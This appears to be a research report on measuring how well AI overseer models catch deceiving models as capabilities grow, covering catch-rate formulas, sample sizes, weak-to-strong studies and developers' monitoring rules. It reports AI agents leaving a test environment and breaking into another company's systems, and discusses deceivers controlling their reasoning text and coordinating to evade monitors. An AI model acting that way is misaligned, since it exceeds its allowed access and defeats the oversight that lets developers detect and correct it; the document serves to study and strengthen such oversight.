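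Sinishaw and colleagues tested nothing between a 14-billion-parameter model and the frontier, so the apparent jump between the open and frontier models could be a gradual rise. They also caution that they ran the two groups on different systems and with different numbers of trials.

In team games of four to six agents in total, most of the open models' advantage disappeared when the number of possible actions rose from two to three. The researchers left the frontier models out of these games because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether those models would have failed too. Agents in the games also couldn't communicate, whereas those in METR's investigation could. The games are weak evidence about coordination on that scale, and they can't show whether the ability is growing gradually or suddenly.

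### When a jump comes from the metric

One reply to the argument from new abilities is that many apparent jumps come from how people measure ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every step right. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the task 12% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% of steps completes it 82% of the time. A moderate improvement on each step therefore looks like a leap to someone who counts only completed tasks.

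The figures for control of the reasoning text support this reply. The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was about three times the previous one in percentage points (44.8 against 14.4), but slightly smaller in log-odds (2.1 against 2.4). A developer who had only the first two models and extended the line in log-odds would have predicted 68% for Astra, not far from the actual 60.9%. Extending the line in percentage points would have given 30.5%. Two increases are too few to establish a law, but they don't look like an ability appearing suddenly.

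A jump can also come from how a measure is defined. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many passes instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its opaque serial depth as 28.6 times that of a related standard model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. Whether the model represents a dramatic change depends on whether a monitor can learn anything from the drafts, which would take an experiment to determine.

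But the reply works only if someone can measure the ability while it is still weak. If the generation before GPT-5.5 Thinking had been another 2.4 lower in log-odds, it would have controlled its text in about 0.16% of tasks. A test with 100 tasks would then have had an 86% chance of recording no successes, and the later rise would have seemed to start from zero. A test with 13,000 tasks would have recorded about 20 successes on average, enough to show that the ability exists.

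Even when an ability grows steadily, it can grow too fast for earlier tests to be useful to a developer. GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same generation as GPT-5.5 Thinking, is about 5 points below Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace, that is less than five months of progress, although the gap for the Thinking version may be somewhat wider. Over the same interval, the odds that the model could control its reasoning text rose about 90-fold, so a pair tested at the start would be a poor guide to a pair at the end.

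The reply fails for changes of architecture. When a developer moves from ordinary text to 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the depth really increases a thousandfold, and measuring it on a different scale doesn't turn this jump into a series of small steps that earlier models could have revealed.

### Whether overseers catch up

Overseers also improve, and some new abilities would help them as much as they help deceivers. An overseer that can reason further without writing out its steps might follow arguments that a weaker model would need spelled out. In the last row of the table, an ability helps both sides equally, so its effects cancel out and the relative-gap claim is true again.

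Until then, only the deceiver has the ability. With a 15-point gap and progress of 14 points a year, this period lasts about 13 months, and several generations of deceiver might be released and replaced in that time. The reply therefore applies better to the long run than to the next release.

Some abilities help a deceiving model without giving the overseer a matching advantage. An overseer's ability to control its own reasoning text doesn't help it read another model's, and a single overseer has no obvious counterpart to coordination among deceivers. A developer could run many overseers that share their findings, but results from a single overseer would no longer apply to that system.

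An overseer that gained the ability to reason without writing it down or to control its reasoning text might also lose its trusted status, because either ability would make scheming easier. The developer would then have to keep using an older overseer that lacks both abilities, and the situation in the last row of the table might never occur.

### A separate test for each ability

A developer can also test for the new abilities directly and report the results next to the catch rate. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers track and publish their models' depth, alongside tests of how well monitors can follow the reasoning. A developer can calculate depth from the model's design before training starts, so a model can't lower the result by underperforming. But ordinary training can make a model's reasoning text harder to understand without changing the model's depth, so low depth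 doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use the text.

This kind of test can show that an ability has appeared, but not how much it lowers the catch rate. No formula converts Astra's 60.9% score on CoT-Control into its chance of getting past a monitor. In terms of the table, the test helps locate T but leaves J unknown.

For abilities that make the reasoning text less useful, an experimenter can estimate J with today's models by withholding the text from the overseer. The drop from 80% to 52% in METR's test of GPT-5 is a rough guide to how much worse the same monitors would do if a similar agent's reasoning text were uninformative. The drop could be larger, because misleading text might be worse than none, and a model that can reason at length without writing might also plan better than GPT-5 did.

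Withholding text doesn't help test coordination, which requires several deceivers at once. Such tests take a lot of compute even in simple games. Each trial of Sinishaw and colleagues' team games took at least four separate model calls, and realistic tasks would need far longer runs. The drop in the team scores suggests that a small group may also be a poor substitute for a large one.

Researchers can only test for abilities that someone has already thought of. One way to find candidates is to ask specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute drew on 25 expert interviews for the report summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examines how oversight could deteriorate as models become more capable. Interviews can add tests to the list, but they will still miss any ability that none of the experts has imagined.

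## Checking whether an older pair predicts a newer one

An experimenter can test whether results from older pairs transfer to newer ones by using the older pairs to predict a newer pair's catch rate, then running the newer pair and checking the prediction. This is possible because the newest models of 2026 are the future models that developers were planning for a few years ago. The test can't reveal an ability that no model has yet, but it shows how well such predictions have worked so far.

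### Building the grid

The grid needs several pairs with the same gap at different levels. Among reasoning models, pairs with an 8-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index can cover about 20 points of level. The grid also needs pairs with other gaps, which METR's chart of near-equal pairs lacked, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell how much the gap itself matters. Every pair does the same tasks, under the same conditions and at the same false positive rate. The experimenter then fits

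log-odds of a catch = a − b·(gap) + c·(level),

where a is a constant, b is the cost of each extra point of gap, and c is the effect of raising both models by one point. The relative-gap claim requires c to be zero, which is the equal-slopes condition in another form. The level can be either the overseer's score or the midpoint of the pair. The choice changes b but not c.

Suppose b is 0.05, c is −0.02, and a pair at the bottom of the range has a catch rate of 60%. A pair 20 points higher with the same gap would have a catch rate of 50%. Widening the first pair's gap by 8 points would also lower its catch rate to 50%.

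An estimate of c close to zero isn't enough to establish the relative-gap claim. If the estimate is −0.01 and its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.02, the data are consistent with no effect of level, but also with a fall from 60% to 40% over 20 points. The experimenter should decide in advance how much drift would matter, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

Errors in the capability scores can also produce a drift that isn't real. Random errors in a score flatten the slope measured against it, and the scores of older models are often less certain. For example, Epoch's interval for GPT-4 is more than three times as wide as its interval for o1. Suppose the true slopes for overseer and deceiver are both 0.06 log-odds per point, but the overseers are mostly older models. Their measured slope might then be 0.048, while the deceivers' is 0.057. In that case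 c appears to be −0.009, and over 20 points the catch rate seems to fall from 50% to 45.5%. Using the same models in both roles largely removes this bias.

The estimate of c also includes the effect of anything else that changed between generations, such as how often models notice they are being tested. A nonzero value therefore shows that the gap alone doesn't predict the catch rate, but not why.

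### How many runs, tasks and models

To compare two catch rates p₁ and p₂, an experimenter needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

deceptive runs per pair. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 50% from 60% takes 385 runs per pair. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

These figures assume independent runs. If the correlation within a task is 0.2 and the experimenter runs each task 20 times, the experiment needs 1,848 runs over 93 tasks instead of 385 runs. With five runs per task, it needs 693 runs over 139 tasks. At that correlation, an experiment with fewer than 77 tasks cannot meet the requirement however many times each task is run, and METR's prototype had six main tasks.

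Giving both pairs the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because some of the luck of having easy or hard tasks cancels out. If the two pairs' task effects have a correlation of 0.75, the requirement at 20 runs per task falls from 1,848 runs to 693, spread across 35 tasks.

The number of innocent runs matters just as much, because these runs set the threshold. Suppose again that the suspicion scores of innocent and deceptive runs follow bell curves of equal width. With 385 independent deceptive runs and 1,000 innocent runs per pair, uncertainty in the two thresholds cuts the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to about 50%. With 120 innocent runs per pair, as in METR's prototype, the chance is about 15%. Restoring the chance to 80% would take roughly 770 deceptive and 2,200 innocent runs per pair.

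Variation between individual models is an even larger obstacle. If each model's skill in its role is again typically 75 Elo points above or below the trend, detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take about 36 separate pairs at each level, even with unlimited runs. With six pairs at each level, the smallest change that researchers could reliably detect would be from 50% to about 73%. Using the same few models in many combinations doesn't solve this, because a model that is unusually good at deception affects every pair it belongs to. After the first few hundred runs per pair, money is better spent on more models than on more runs.

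### Predicting the pair that was left out

The experimenter next removes from the grid every pair that includes a new model, fits the formula to the rest, and writes down a prediction before looking at the newest results. Removing every such pair is important because a developer planning for the next generation has no results for the new model. When Costa and Vicente tested their formula for a small version of Mafia, they left out combinations of models at random, so the data used for fitting probably included most of those models in other games. That is a good test of whether the formula can fill gaps in a grid, but not of whether it can predict results for a new model.

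Testing two predictions is more informative than testing one. Suppose a fit that uses only the gap predicts a catch rate of 60% for the newest pair, and a fit that also uses the level predicts 48%. The overseer then catches 190 of 385 deceptive runs, or 49%. The sampling error is about 2.5 points, so the second prediction looks much better. But if skill in each role varies by 75 Elo points, a prediction of 60% is consistent with catch rates from about 31% to 83%, so one pair isn't enough to choose between the fits. The experimenter has to predict each generation from the ones before it and compare the fits' average errors.

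A result from a neighbouring field suggests that this kind of prediction can work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that the capability gap between attacker and target predicted attack success across more than 600 pairs. It also tested curves fitted to one model family on models from other families.

OpenAI has tried a much simpler check, in which only the overseer is new. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company ran its newer monitors on a replay of the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the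 break-in.

Replaying old transcripts takes few resources, and it measures how much a better overseer helps against the same deceiver. But the replay covered only one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it expanded its monitoring, and it gives no false positive rate. Replaying transcripts also can't show how a newer deceiver would have behaved, so a full test of transfer has to run new deceivers as well.

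### The first grid

Experiments on grids of weak and strong models go back to December 2023, when Burns and colleagues trained strong students on labels from weak supervisors. The students were not adversaries, but the study is useful here because it varied the student and supervisor separately, using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

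The study measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's ceiling − supervisor's score).

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

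PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. If the supervisor scores 86% and the ceiling is 90%, a two-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5. In the first example, the same error changes it by only 0.07.

The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Typical PGR | With a larger supervisor | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
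| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the weakest supervisors to above 40% for small gaps | Rises | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Little change |

The language results conflict with any rule based on the gap alone. A larger student widens the gap and a larger supervisor narrows it, so under such a rule one of these changes would have to lower the PGR, but both raised it. This argument works on any scale that gives larger models higher scores. At a constant gap, then, the PGR on these benchmarks rose with the level of the pair. The chess results are compatible with a gap-only rule, because widening the gap hurt and narrowing it helped. The result therefore depended on the task, as it did in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues.

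The results also depended on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. A change of method can therefore reverse the effect of the gap, so a curve fitted to results from one method may be a poor predictor of results from another.

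They also tried crossing wide gaps in steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. Using two intermediate models clearly helped in chess, where wide gaps did the most harm, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences.

The researchers checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could have led them to choose methods that happened to suit those tests. To guard against this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. This precaution is worth copying. An experimenter who adjusts an overseer's prompt while building a grid could set aside the newest deceiver and half of the side tasks.

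### Why the first grid may not predict later ones

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The first is that a future model trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including any mistakes, and might learn to repeat them. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small language models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did. If future students can imitate their supervisors more easily, the favourable trend on language tasks might weaken or reverse.

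The second reason is that the students' training data probably included similar tasks. Burns and colleagues ran a small check with image models, in which a student pretrained without classification labels still did much better than its supervisor, the old image classifier AlexNet. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on such exposure, but the check doesn't test superhuman knowledge.

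They proposed testing whether a similar pattern appears when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models. They also left open whether scaling laws can be used to extrapolate errors across many orders of magnitude, the same problem a developer faces with catch rates.

Later papers have mostly tried to explain or improve the training method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, finds that the main restrictions come from the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. The warning agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that when a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

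*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares a weak model before and after alignment training and uses the difference to produce examples with fewer errors for the student. This gave consistent improvements across several model families. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps PGR as its measure. Both are useful extensions, but a better method at each gap doesn't show that results from an older pair predict results from a newer one.

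*CritICL* (2026) is closer to a test of transfer. It sorted models' mistakes into types and compared how common each type was in weak and strong models. The order was similar within each family, with a rank correlation between the combined weak models and the strong one of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. The correlation was lower, at 0.79, between a single small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the two shared seven of the ten most common types. The exact frequencies changed with model size.

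If overseers follow the same pattern, a developer could use several older overseers to predict which kinds of deception will be hardest for a newer one from the same family to catch. Predicting the catch rate is harder, because it depends on the frequencies that changed. The study also looked only at unintentional mistakes.

None of this work shows how a strong model behaves when it tries to mislead its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) raises a related danger, that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong one, but does not test it for lack of suitable data.

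### What a result can support

The most modest claim a developer can make is that the same pair will do about as well on new tasks of the same kind. This requires enough runs and tasks to measure the catch rate properly, but no theory about capability. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of 385 independent deceptive runs, with 2,200 innocent runs used to set the threshold. The uncertainty is about 5.5 points in each direction, so the developer should plan on a catch rate of about 64%. The developer needs to repeat the test after any change to the set-up, including changes to either model (even a silent update), the overseer's prompt or thinking time, the length of the tasks, or what the overseer can read.

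A claim about a later pair with the same gap requires the whole grid, a narrow interval for c, and a fit that has already predicted the results of several newer pairs not used in fitting. If the 95% interval for c runs from −0.03 to 0.03, the effect of level alone could lower a catch rate of 70% to about 60% for a pair 15 points higher, and to 49% for a pair 30 points higher.

The margin has to be even larger if nobody has tested either of the new models. With a typical variation of 75 Elo points in each role, the lower limit for the pair 15 points higher drops from 60% to about 39%. If the developer tests the new overseer against existing deceivers, only the new deceiver's skill is unknown, and the limit rises to about 47%.

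This claim should lapse when the pair moves further above the tested range than the developer allowed for, or when a newer pair's catch rate falls outside the predicted interval. It should also lapse as soon as a deceiver gains an ability that the models in the grid lacked, even if its general score has barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have been such a case, because it could control its reasoning text far better than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

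The most ambitious claim is about a gap wider than any the developer has tested at the relevant level. The evidence for it has to come from wide gaps among older models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 32.5 points below Claude Fable 5, so that pair could help predict how an overseer at 150 would do against a deceiver at 182. This prediction depends on both the relative-gap claim and the shape of the curve, which could flatten or steepen beyond the tested gaps. The margin should therefore include the error in b, multiplied by the extra gap, as well as the error from level. The developer should run a new test as soon as a model exists that makes the wider gap testable, and before the overseer has to watch that model outside of tests.

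### An overseer that stays the same

If a developer keeps the same trusted overseer for years while frontier models gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, the gap between the overseer and the frontier grows at the same rate.

The overseer's score is constant in this case, so if level is defined as that score, c no longer matters and the catch rate depends only on b. The developer can estimate b by testing the actual overseer against a series of deceivers, without assuming that the relative-gap claim is true.

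Suppose the gap today is 15 points, the catch rate is 70%, and each further point lowers the log-odds by 0.05, with a plausible worst case of 0.07:

| Time from now | Gap | Expected catch rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 months | 22.5 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 year | 30 | 52% | 45% |
| 2 years | 45 | 34% | 22% |

If the developer's safety plan requires a catch rate of at least 60%, we expect the overseer to fall short in about seven months, or five in the worst case. The table leaves out the uncertainty in today's 70% catch rate. Allowing for the 5.5-point margin from the earlier example shortens the worst case to less than three months.

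Model capability also rises in jumps. In the worst case, the overseer drops below 60% once the deceiver is more than 6.3 points stronger, and GPT-6 Astra was about 5 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. A calendar schedule could leave the developer relying on an outdated result for months after a large release. It makes more sense to test the overseer against every new deceiver before deployment and keep the scheduled date as a backstop.

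Every new deceiver in this case is stronger than all the earlier ones, so the prediction always extends beyond the data. The developer can check how far off such predictions are by fitting b to the weaker deceivers, predicting the result for the strongest existing one, and comparing that with the actual result.

### What should trigger a new test

A trigger needs a measure that different people can check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a series of capability thresholds and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model. It suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence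 to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on which monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of test questions. But Pachocki himself acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A deceiver could therefore become much more capable through longer reasoning without setting off a trigger based on perplexity alone. Any single scale will fail to measure some gains, so a developer should test again when the first of several triggers is met: a rise in general capability, a jump in a specific ability, or a change of architecture.

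OpenAI's monitoring rules combine two kinds of trigger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company required its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. These triggers determine where the monitors run, and a paired test would add a check on whether they are still good enough for the stronger model.

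### What OpenAI asks of monitoring during training

A developer eventually has to use its claims about its overseer to make a decision, such as whether to continue a training run. It can present those claims in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because new levels of capability bring complexity that is hard to anticipate.

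The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI's guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall (a high catch rate). Urgent alerts should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause if nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time, and that any one of several senior managers should be able to veto a run.

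A paired test can provide evidence that an overseer catches most deceptive runs. But false alarms are disruptive when they trigger automatic pauses, so a catch rate measured at a 5% false positive rate may be of little use. If the suspicion scores for innocent and deceptive runs follow bell curves of equal width, an overseer that catches 70% of deceptive runs at a 5% false positive rate catches only 18% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent runs with no false alarms.

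OpenAI's system has several layers, and more thorough reviewers check what the first layer flags, so the first layer can produce many more false alarms than the final one. The experimenter then has to measure the catch rate of the whole system. If the first layer catches 90% of deceptive runs and the reviewers confirm 80% of those, the system catches 72%.

The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a run. A paired test could use similar thresholds to decide when a catch rate is unreliable.

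The deceiver also keeps improving during training. If it gains 5 points and b is 0.05, a catch rate of 70% at the start of the run falls to about 64% by the end. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how well monitors can follow a model during training and before deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. A paired test could follow the same schedule, using versions of the model saved at different points in the run as deceivers.

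Before the run starts, no saved version of the new model exists, so the developer can only predict from older pairs, with the wide margin that untested models require. Once the first saved version exists, the developer can test the overseer against it and replace part of that prediction with a measurement. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so even after a good result, the developer would still need to test the overseer separately for deployment, where the tasks may be longer and the model may have access to more systems.
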